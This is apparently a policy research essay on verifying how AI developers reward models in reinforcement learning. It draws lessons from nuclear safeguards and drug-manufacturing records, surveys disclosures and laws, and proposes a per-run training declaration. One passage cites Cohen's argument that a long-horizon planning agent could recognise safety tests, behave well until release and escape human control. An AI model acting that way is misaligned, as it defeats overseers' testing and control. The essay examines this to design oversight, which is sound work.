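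In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from a US national laboratory, former inspectors recall that North Korea voluntarily allowed them to take the first wipe samples because it did not know how much the analysis could by then reveal. An AI verifier may not be able to rely on similar ignorance, because a developer will probably learn from published research which tests to expect.

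### Reading a reactor's history from its graphite

A reactor can retain evidence of how much plutonium it made even after its fuel is removed. North Korea's reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons, and graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron. In 1993, the physicist Steve Fetter proposed that inspectors could use these impurities to estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium production.

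Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly does, so the ratio between them falls as the reactor runs:

R = R₀ · e^(−σΦ)

R₀ is the natural ratio, about 0.25. Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. σ is about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres, so the ratio falls to 0.17 after 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre and to 0.04 after 5 × 10²⁰. Because inspectors measure a ratio, they do not need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained. For longer exposures they use elements that change more slowly, such as titanium.

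The same neutrons turn uranium in the fuel into plutonium, so inspectors can estimate total plutonium production by taking small samples from many parts of the core and using a computer model of the reactor. Under good conditions, the estimate is accurate to within a few percent. Inspectors can then compare it with the state's declaration.

This evidence is very hard to fake because the graphite forms the body of the reactor, and changing its isotopes throughout would be an enormous task. However, the evidence does not show where the plutonium went. The nearest equivalent in AI is the trace that reinforcement learning leaves in a model's weights, but ordinary training settings such as the learning rate also affect that trace.

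### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa presented a different problem because its bomb material was highly enriched uranium from an enrichment plant, not plutonium from a reactor. It signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the country's inventory was complete. By then, South Africa had shut down the plant and secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons.

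The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors reconstructed the plant's history from its records. They compared accounts of uranium entering and leaving with daily operating data, including electricity use since 1980. They made random consistency checks throughout and studied periods of fluctuating production in detail. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.

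Inspectors also had to establish that the records were genuine. According to inspectors quoted by PNNL, agencies from several countries, including the FBI, dated samples of the paper and ink. One inspector spent so long recreating 15 years of operations with hand calculators that he came to recognise the operators' individual habits, which he thought nobody could have faked. Digital training logs have no paper or ink to test. A cryptographic commitment can help date them, but only if the developer lodged it when the logs were made.

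The reconstruction at first showed an apparent discrepancy in the amount of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The plant may have measured its enriched uranium carefully but not the leftover depleted uranium, which had little financial value. A developer may likewise log a model's final scores carefully but keep poor records of discarded rollouts, although a verifier would need both.

The 1992 report found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete and did not mention a weapons programme. South Africa's president disclosed the programme in March 1993. One former inspector says that if he had not, the IAEA would have had to raise the subject, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. A consistent account of the material had shown little about its purpose, just as a consistent compute ledger shows little about what the compute was used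 for.

After the disclosure, inspectors examined thousands more records and compared the plant's capacity with its declared output. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says clarifications from South Africa and a closer reading of the records had greatly reduced the discrepancy. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* instead attributes the match to counting previously unreported uranium from the weapons programme.

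To check the weapons themselves, inspectors matched identification numbers on surviving parts with logbooks showing how each device was built. Some gaps remained because South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices. The IAEA first listed South Africa among countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in its statement for 2010.

South Africa's cooperation made much of this possible. The government let inspectors go anywhere they asked, and they had completed 22 missions by September 1993. In North Korea, the IAEA could detect deception from a few samples but could not measure its extent without access.

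### Why a clean drug can still be illegal

Since 1962, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not follow current good manufacturing practice. The FDA does not have to show that any pill is impure or too weak.

The rule exists partly because manufacturers cannot test every dose. A sterility test, for example, uses up the vials it examines. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, its chance of finding even one is about

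1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

With 100 contaminated vials, the chance of detecting contamination is still only 18%. A clean test is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the batch unless the factory also controlled how it made the vials.

The main evidence of that control is the batch record. It lists the ingredients and equipment, the date of each important step, and the people who performed and checked it. Staff have to record each step as they do it. They also compare the actual yield with the expected yield, and must investigate any unexplained difference. The manufacturer has to keep the record for at least a year after the batch expires, with some exceptions for products with no expiry date.

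Process validation tests how a drug is made. The FDA expects a manufacturer to design a process, show that it reliably produces good batches under commercial conditions, and monitor it for as long as production continues. A manufacturer that changes the mixing time cannot assume that the earlier results still apply.

The FDA's data-integrity guidance covers the records behind these claims. Each entry should be readable, original, accurate, recorded when the work was done and traceable to the person who made it. Computer systems should keep an audit trail, a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted data. The guidance also addresses selective reporting, because a laboratory can repeat a failed test until it passes and then submit only the genuine record of the last attempt.

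FDA inspectors usually arrive at US factories unannounced. The agency traditionally gave foreign factories notice, but said in 2025 that it would make more surprise visits abroad. Since 2012, US law has also treated a drug as adulterated if the factory that made it delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so a company cannot avoid a penalty by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

### Ranbaxy's false records

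The Indian company Ranbaxy sold generic drugs in the United States. The FDA relied partly on data from Ranbaxy's own laboratories. In 2004, a manager asked an employee, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data behind the company's drug applications. Thakur concluded that much of it was false. He left the company and contacted the FDA in 2005.

The FDA then inspected Ranbaxy's factories and in 2008 blocked imports of more than 30 of its drugs. At the time, the agency said it had no evidence that Ranbaxy had shipped defective products. It could act anyway because the law covered how the factories operated.

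In May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal penalties and civil settlements. It admitted giving false dates for stability tests, which check whether a drug stays effective throughout its shelf life. Laboratory staff had run some tests weeks or months after the reported dates, and others within days of each other instead of months apart.

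Investigators needed the laboratory's original data to expose this, because a report with plausible dates and results would not have revealed it. Thakur gave them reason to look for that data. He received about $48.6 million under a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. The settlement came eight years after he first contacted the FDA.

Ranbaxy still needed inspections after the settlement, despite the large penalty. In January 2014, the FDA barred drug ingredients from another of its factories after finding that staff had retested failed samples to get acceptable results.

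### What carries over to model training

| Feature | Nuclear safeguards | Drug manufacturing | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records made at the time | Operating logs and stock accounts | Batch records and test data | Code, rollouts, rewards and checkpoints |
| Independent total | Uranium and plutonium | Ingredients and expected yield | Chip-hours, which suit many kinds of work |
| Physical traces | Isotope ratios | Impurities, for some faults | Changes in weights, with several possible causes |
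| Repetition | Plants run for years | Factories repeat a validated process | Large runs often differ from one another |
| Access | Treaty rights that a state may resist | Legal right of entry | Mostly by agreement with the developer |
| Response to false records | Referral to the IAEA's board and the Security Council | Import bans, fines and prosecution | Depends on whether a law covers the claim |

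Of the practices in these two fields, keeping records as the work happens transfers best to AI training. The logs that developers already keep for each training episode could serve as a batch record, with an audit trail to show any later changes. Drug manufacturing rules would also require developers to keep these logs, explain discrepancies, and report failed attempts along with successful ones.

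Drug law's approach to penalties can also be applied to AI training without new technology. In the US, selling an adulterated drug can be an offence even if the seller did not intend it, but intent to defraud makes the offence more serious. A rule on AI training could require a developer to correct an accidental breach and reserve the heaviest penalties for falsified records. Without that distinction, a developer that found an error in its own logs might be tempted not to report it.

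Process validation applies only partly to AI training. A drug factory makes the same product many times, so inspectors can compare a suspicious batch with earlier ones. A developer may train a flagship model once, with new environments and graders that change during the run. The developer could still validate the parts it reuses, such as the program that assembles grader inputs, by feeding in forbidden information and checking that the program removes it.

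The largest difference is that AI training has no equivalent of conserved nuclear material. Plutonium still exists after someone moves or divides it, and producing it leaves bulky waste, but a developer could erase the records of a training run. Inspectors could use chip-hours as an independent measure of total computation, but not to tell which kinds of reward it was used for.

### Disputes over the nuclear analogy

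Shavit defends the comparison by pointing out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, for bombs. Governments still found a way to allow one use and restrict the other, and Shavit thinks they might do the same for beneficial and dangerous AI training.

An instrument can measure how enriched uranium is, but nobody has a comparable test to determine from a finished model whether its developer rewarded individual steps or final results. The nuclear analogy therefore works better for monitoring chips than for checking rewards.

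Harack and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think agreements to share AI knowledge or resources could be about as verifiable as earlier agreements on technologies such as civilian nuclear energy, but that rules on what computers may calculate pose "fundamentally new challenges". Still, they do not conclude that digital activity is inherently harder to verify than physical activity, and they point out that cryptography already supports verification across the internet.

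That reply is strongest when the question is whether a record is authentic or has changed. Cryptography cannot establish whether a grader's score counts as an outcome reward.

Kelley also cautions that the IAEA's success in disarming South Africa, Iraq and Libya does not by itself mean it could succeed elsewhere. The inspectors' powers, the conditions they worked in and the cooperation they received were completely different in each country, and he finds no single template in the three cases.

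## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Until August 2025, AI developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish about training, whereas drug companies have to keep batch records and states under nuclear safeguards have to declare their nuclear material. That month, the EU AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect. Some developers have described in detail the rewards they used in training, but the leading American companies have said little about theirs.

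### What developers have published since 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI said it trained o1 with a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and showed accuracy rising with training compute, on a chart with no figures on its compute axis. It did not name the algorithm, describe what earned a reward, or give the length of an episode. The post mentions test cases and a learned scoring function, but OpenAI used those to choose which of many finished programs to submit in a contest, so they do not show what OpenAI rewarded during training.

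DeepSeek's paper on R1, released four months later, is far more specific. It names the algorithm, GRPO, and gives the formula. For mathematics and programming, the reward came from checking the final answer or running tests. For general questions, DeepSeek used trained reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

The peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published in September 2025, added settings and costs. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question and capped each at 32,768 tokens, then doubled the cap after 8,200 updates. Readers can infer from these disclosures that the main reward was outcome-based and that the horizon was the whole response. They still have to trust DeepSeek's account of the run, since peer reviewers don't inspect training logs.

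xAI's announcement of Grok 4, in July 2025, was mostly about scale. The company said it had run reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times the compute of its earlier runs. It had also extended its "verifiable" training data from mainly mathematics and programming to many other subjects. Verifiable data suggest rewards for correct final results, but xAI did not describe its graders or give a limit on actions.

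Zhang and colleagues describe Olmo 3, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, as a fully open family of models that comes with its training data. The institute also published the training code, so outsiders can read the graders themselves rather than a description of them. Few developers publish this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. With most "open" models, outsiders can download the weights but cannot see which rewards the developer used in training.

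OpenAI's description of its reinforcement learning has barely changed since o1. In 2024, it wrote that o1 learns to refine its strategies, correct its mistakes and try different approaches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes much the same behavior and doesn't specify an algorithm, reward source or episode length. For training data, it mentions only "diverse datasets", whereas OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and its GPT-5.6 card listed public web pages, material from partners, and contributions from users and trainers. OpenAI describes the data at greater length in a separate document that EU law requires.

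Anthropic's most informative statements about its graders are about mistakes. In its 2026 risk reports, it estimated how often its reward code could read the chain of thought by mistake. OpenAI has reported a similar error. Google stated in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro that it used reinforcement learning on data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Neither Anthropic nor Google gives a maximum episode length in these statements.

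A dash in the table means that the developer's documents described above do not give the fact. The Astra row covers the training section of the system card, the EU document and a remark to reporters.

| Model | Algorithm | Reward source | Grader inputs | Episode length | Compute | Other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | – | – | – | – | Chart without figures | – |
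| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO | Answer checks, tests, reward models | Partly | Token limit | Chip-hours | Described |
| Grok 4 (2025) | – | "Verifiable" data | – | – | Cluster size and a ratio | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | – | – | – | – | Type of chip | Synthetic data, models not named |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Variant of GRPO | Answer checks, tests, model judge | In the released code | Token limit | Given | Models named |
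| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | – | – | Leaks of the chain of thought | – | – | Earlier models' transcripts |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | – | – | – | – | Number of GPUs | Three models named, others not |

Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reports an OpenAI vice-president's statement that training Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs. To enter this in a compute ledger, a verifier would also need to know how long the GPUs ran and how much of that time went into reinforcement learning.

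Even the best entries in the table give limits on tokens, not actions. An agent with a limit of 32,768 tokens could take 200 short actions or use all the tokens on one.

### Whether disclosure has grown

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics.

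The scores before and after the fall are not directly comparable, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and raised the standard for several others. It also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14. But scores also fell for companies assessed in both years, by 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously given. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

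Part of each score reflects how much effort the company made. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that the companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

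The overall score is also a poor guide to what a company discloses about rewards. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, but DeepSeek was assessed on R1, and readers can classify that model's rewards from its paper. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, partly by disclosing a lot of information unrelated to reinforcement learning.

The index covers 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current in October 2026. General disclosure had therefore probably shrunk by the end of 2025, though by less than 18 points on a fixed standard. Disclosure about rewards has been mixed. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute published more than OpenAI had with o1, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed faults in their graders that were missing from earlier release documents.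 None of the large American companies in the table has published enough to show whether it would comply with a limit of 50 actions.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also include the compute used and where the data came from. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they fall into the act's most capable class, models with systemic risk.

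For the bug-fixing agent, a full answer might be that training rewards the model when the tests pass at the end of an episode of up to 200 actions. But a developer could also write that the model is optimised for correct and helpful responses, and that might satisfy Annex XI's wording too. Annex XI arguably covers reward type, but it does not mention episode length or the training horizon.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, includes a Model Documentation Form based on Annex XI. The form repeats the annex's phrase about what the model is designed to optimise for but requires only a general description of the training process. Its sample answer describes two stages in a few sentences, predicting the next word and then learning from human preferences. An answer at that level of detail would reveal almost nothing about a developer's graders. Meta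 declined to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, so neither has promised to use the form, though Annex XI still applies to both.

Developers must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, but the public does not see it, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty. It can ask for further information and, if that is insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. This power comes closest to what a verifier of rewards would need, because source code includes the code for graders. But nobody has to check the documentation routinely, and the Commission would need to know enough to ask about graders.

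Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and they also apply to incorrect or misleading answers. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which is large enough to matter to a developer considering a false answer.

The act separately requires a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses the official template, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. It also states that OpenAI made synthetic training data with models including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as well as specialised internal models and third-party models, which it does not name. A verifier tracing Astra's lineage could therefore start with three named models but would not know how many others were used.

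The summary doesn't show whether OpenAI selected any of that synthetic data by final result, or how many actions the examples contained. According to another entry, experienced professionals helped create data representing real office work. OpenAI might have used this data as text for the model to copy or as tasks with rewards, and the template has no question that distinguishes these uses.

The template's figures are also too coarse for a ledger. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which includes both 11 trillion and 100 trillion. Developers may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate. If that term covers rollouts, the total could omit an entire reinforcement learning run.

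### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations used for later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but the law does not require developers to describe the reinforcement learning.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report with the model's intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The required items do not include the reward types or horizons used in training. The act would therefore help enforce a limit on outcome rewards mainly if the developer had written that limit into its framework.

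The developer can redact the public versions of the framework and the report to protect trade secrets, or for security or legal reasons. It must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of risks from models the developer uses internally. The law does not require anyone to audit the developer's claims. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

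New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require developers to state how they reward their models. As amended, it largely follows California's approach by requiring developers to publish frameworks and banning false statements, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers, and its staff could learn to ask about training. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

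Illinois's SB 315 differs in that it provides for audits, starting in 2028. Their value for verifying reward types and horizons will depend largely on how precisely developers word their commitments. An auditor can be more useful than a published framework if the developer has made a specific promise and the auditor can inspect the records behind it. If the developer promises only to manage risks responsibly, the auditor has no stated limit on rewards to check the grader code against.

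### The White House accord and recent investigations

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms do not specify what developers must disclose about rewards or what the auditor may examine, so the auditor could check graders only if the company chose to include them in the audit.

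Investigators may obtain more than any of these disclosure rules require. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency can compel companies to produce documents, which could include reward code and training logs, but it normally keeps them confidential. Earlier in September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. Such investigations start from a suspected harm, so they are a poor way to confirm that a developer kept a precautionary limit when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

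### Developers' reasons for secrecy

OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's raw chain of thought, along with user experience and the wish to keep monitoring the model's reasoning. Competitive advantage is also a reason to keep reward details secret. If a rival learned that outcome rewards still worked well on episodes of 2,000 actions, it could put its compute into that approach without repeating the developer's failed experiments.

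DeepSeek published its algorithm and reward rules and continued to compete, which partly answers the concern that disclosure would hurt a developer commercially. But its paper described fairly simple tasks with checkable answers, and a company with hundreds of carefully built environments may have more to lose. A better answer is to give the facts to an outsider in confidence, as the EU's documentation rules and OpenAI's agreement with METR already allow. A developer could also state, for example, that no episode exceeded 50 actions, which would not reveal any grader, prompt or solution.

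More recently, OpenAI has emphasised safety. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents copying model capabilities as a national security problem and argues for protecting exact reasoning traces for cyber safety. These concerns are a good reason not to publish rollouts, especially from a model that can attack well-protected computer systems, but a much weaker reason to withhold a reward type or a maximum length, because a rival cannot train a student model on either.

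Monitoring is another reason to let regulators read a model's reasoning privately. OpenAI wanted to leave o1's reasoning unaltered so that it could be monitored, but did not want to show users reasoning it had not trained to follow its policies. Regulators can read the reasoning without creating this conflict, as long as the developer does not then reward the model for how its reasoning looks.

Wan and colleagues suggest a less principled explanation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the researchers' index, from which the researchers infer that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies disclose least. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to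 other businesses and has less to lose from revealing how it trains a frontier agent.

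## Designing a reporting requirement

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal to make developers report how they train agents. It called for mandatory reporting and production controls on "long-term planning agents". In a podcast interview with Jakub Kraus, Michael Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. His central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon.

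The proposal would ban some long-term planning agents (LTPAs), not just require developers to report them. A 2024 summary by CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, quotes the central recommendation: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". Cohen argues that nobody can safely test whether such an agent would escape human control, because an agent that recognises the test can behave well until its release. He told Kraus that regulators should instead estimate the resources and training regime needed to build a dangerous agent. To apply those estimates, regulators would need developers to report the resources and training regime they use.

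Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however capable they are. This exemption makes a model's lineage important, because a model fine-tuned on transcripts from an outcome-trained agent is also an imitator, but of a planner rather than a person.

Two of the same researchers helped write *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a more detailed reporting scheme published the same month. It would have developers describe current and upcoming training runs to the government, including compute, data filtering, human feedback, training techniques and "training objectives (e.g., reward functions)". This covers reward type, though not explicitly the horizon.

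Others would regulate what agents do instead of how developers train them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues for limiting how many actions an agent may take on its own. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and controlling an agent's agency directly. A regulator could enforce such limits without knowing anything about rewards, but doing so would not show whether a developer had kept a promise about training.

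### Seven fields for each run

A model declaration could have seven fields, each linked to a commitment to the underlying logs. It would also list every cluster the developer used, so a verifier could compare the declared runs with total chip-hours.

**Data source.** The developer states who or what wrote the training text, lists the environments, and describes any filter used to select which rollouts to keep.

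The grader entry lists each version of the grader and exactly what inputs it received. If the grader is a model, the developer should also test it on rollouts with planted faults and report how many it accepts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends similar evidence for deployed agents that rely on model judges.

If a grader was trained, the developer reports what shares of its training labels came from people, from formal checks and from episode results.

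The developer reports the full distribution of episode lengths, measured in actions, along with the maximum length and the rule for when an episode restarts. This information also helps with safety testing. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that evaluations should match the length of the tasks the model performs in real use.

The developer supplies its credit rule, the formula that turns scores into credit, including the discount factor and any value estimates. The label "step rewards" is too vague because such rewards can add up to the final result. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on a mathematical problem unrelated to language models, uses step rewards that do this.

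**Compute.** This entry covers operations, chip-hours and location, with generation, grading and weight updates listed separately. A cloud company could file its own figures for comparison. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required cloud providers to report large training runs. A 2024 proposal described by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) covered both developers and computing providers.

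**Lineage.** The developer names every model that supplied weights, training text or grades.

A reporting requirement should define "horizon", because the term is used in more than one way. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "living document" that records what a system is optimised for and how that changes. In discussing chatbots, it uses "time horizon" to mean the amount of conversation the model can read. A developer asked only for its "horizon" could therefore honestly report that amount instead of the horizon used for rewards in training.

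### A completed declaration

Suppose a fictional developer trains Fenwick 2, a coding agent with 30 billion active parameters, under the hypothetical ban on outcome rewards for episodes longer than 50 actions. The combined test of label origin and reach of credit determines whether a reward counts as outcome-based. The compute figures are based on average episode lengths of 30,000, 20,000 and 90,000 tokens.

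| Field | Run 1: fine-tuning | Run 2: bug fixing | Run 3: long repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | 60,000 transcripts from Fenwick 1 that passed tests | 4 million of its own rollouts, 60 environments | 500,000 of its own rollouts, 12 environments |
| Grader and inputs | Test suite, given the final files | Test suite, given the final files | A model, given the files and one proposed action |
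| Origin of labels | Test results | Test results | 85% human judgements, 15% test results from episodes of up to 30 actions |
| Episode lengths | Median 22, maximum 50 | Median 18, maximum 212, with 16,000 above 50 | Median 140, maximum 300 |
| Credit rule | Equal weight for every action | Full credit for the final result | Each action's own score only |
| Compute (operations) | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²², including the grader |
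| Lineage | An open base model and Fenwick 1 | Final checkpoint of run 1 | Final checkpoint of run 2; grader built on the same base model |
| Developer's assessment | Outcome reward, within the limit | Outcome reward, accidental breach | Process reward, ruling requested |

Run 1 is permitted because the developer kept only short transcripts, although it selected them by outcome.

The breach in run 2 happened because two environments lacked the setting that ends an episode at 50 actions, so 0.4% of episodes ran longer and were still rewarded for passing the tests. The median length of 18 actions would not have revealed this. A verifier reading random rollouts would need about 750 to have a 95% chance of seeing a long one. With a complete list of episode lengths, the verifier could find them all by sorting.

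Run 3 is ambiguous. The developer trained its grader partly on test results, which suggests an outcome reward. But those results came from short episodes, which the rule does not cover, and the grader scores each repair without access to its result. The regulator could ask the developer to retrain the grader without the disputed 15% of labels and rescore a sample of rollouts. If the scores hardly change, the developer can drop those labels with little loss. If they change a lot, short-term test results are influencing the agent's behavior over 300 actions, and the regulator has a good reason to treat the reward as outcome-based.

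### When to file, and who must

A declaration filed before training gives a regulator time to object, but it describes a plan that can become inaccurate when developers change graders and environments during training. A declaration filed afterwards can be accurate, but by then it is too late to object before the model is trained. Reporting during the run produces the best evidence because the developer commits to its logs as they are produced, but it requires building the reporting into the training software.

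A workable combination would be a one-page notice before the run, automatic commitments during it, and the full declaration before anyone uses the model. The declaration should be due before use inside the company as well as before public release. OpenAI's July account describes incidents serious enough that the company paused internal deployment of a new model, so a deadline tied to public release would have come too late.

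Compute thresholds are easy to apply but poorly suited to this rule. Cohen described them to Kraus as crude, and Osogami objects that much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from computation during use. Training can also fall below the thresholds. Fenwick 2's three runs took about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which 1,000 chips could finish in under a day at the speed assumed for the compute ledger. Even if pretraining the base model took 3 × 10²⁴, the total would be below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for the most capable models and California's 10²⁶.

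The threshold could apply to the developer instead of the run. Any company that controls more than a certain number of chips would declare all its reinforcement learning, however small each run. This would spare universities and most start-ups, but it would miss a small company that trains a capable open model over long horizons. Lowering the threshold would catch more such companies but leave the regulator with more declarations than it could check.

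### Who can read the declaration

The public tier could contain the number of runs, their reward types, the longest episode and any confirmed breaches. The regulator would receive all seven fields in confidence. Auditors would read the grader code, rollouts and training code on the developer's premises.

Kolt and colleagues would similarly give details of training only to governments, but would share information about risks with outside experts and with developers that contribute reports. They also suggest removing names from some reports shared outside government. After a breach like the one in run 2, this would let other developers check for the same missing setting without embarrassing the company that found it.

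When a declaration is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has understood it or even read it. Kolt and colleagues list technical competence, information security and independence among the qualities a recipient needs, all of which take money. IFP, a US think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although that is for broader work on automated AI research. But declarations in a common format would be easier to compare. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) suggests that Federal Trade Commission staff could use Reward Reports to compare the assumptions behind different companies' systems.

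### Errors and missing records

A developer that finds an accidental breach should have to correct its declaration within a fixed period, perhaps 14 days. Whether it does so depends partly on the penalties. If the fine for concealment is €20 million and the developer sees a 5% chance that anyone else will find the breach, the expected fine for concealing it is €1 million. If the fine for reporting promptly were higher than that, concealment would be cheaper than reporting.

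Kolt and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for developers that report, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A developer might abuse a safe harbour by breaking the rule on purpose, "discovering" the breach after training and keeping the better model. To prevent this, the regulator could waive the fine but still require the developer to return to a checkpoint from before the breach. For run 2, that could mean repeating most of the run, which might tempt even an honest developer to say nothing. A fairer rule might require retraining only when the breach affects more than a set share of episodes or the developer has had a similar breach before.

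A duty to report errors can also discourage people from looking for them. Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may test safety less rigorously if they have to disclose the results. The law could therefore require regular scans of episode lengths and grader inputs, so that developers can't avoid reporting errors by not looking for them.

Missing records need their own penalty, as in drug regulation. Otherwise, a developer that broke the rules would benefit from losing its logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a regime can treat refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that it conceals a substantive one. Because a presumption of guilt would be harsh on a developer whose disks failed, the regulator could let the developer rebut it with backups, commitments and its cloud provider's records, and scale the penalty to the share of the training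 run's records that is missing.

### When training methods change

The declaration could cover any process in which a judgement of a model's output affects later changes to its weights. This includes filtered fine-tuning and would probably include most future substitutes for current methods. A list of named algorithms would soon be out of date, and developers could avoid the requirement by renaming their methods.

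The requirement would also cover some learning after release. Osogami describes agents that search for a good sequence of steps, then update the underlying model to perform similar tasks without the search. If the agent chooses the sequence because the task succeeded, the update uses an outcome reward, even though no engineer launched a training run. The developer would have to declare such updates periodically.

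A broad definition leaves developers less sure what to report, and cautious ones will report too much. The regulator could publish rulings on borderline cases, such as the grader in run 3, and review the definitions every year. Frequent changes would make declarations harder to compare across years, so each declaration should state which version of the rules it follows.

### The argument for combining evidence

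Even a well-designed declaration is only a claim, and no single kind of evidence can confirm all of it. Harack and colleagues conclude that because every verification tool is imperfect, verifiers often have to combine tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. The argument has three premises:

1. Each kind of evidence misses some violations.
2. Different kinds miss different violations.
3. Faking several kinds consistently costs more than faking one.

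If all three hold, a combination should deter violations that no single kind of evidence would.

The first premise is well supported for rewards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful. It describes six largely independent layers of verification and expects that each, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. But that expectation applies to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and much of the technology does not exist yet. The paper's scope might include a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, such as a ban on outcome rewards for long episodes.

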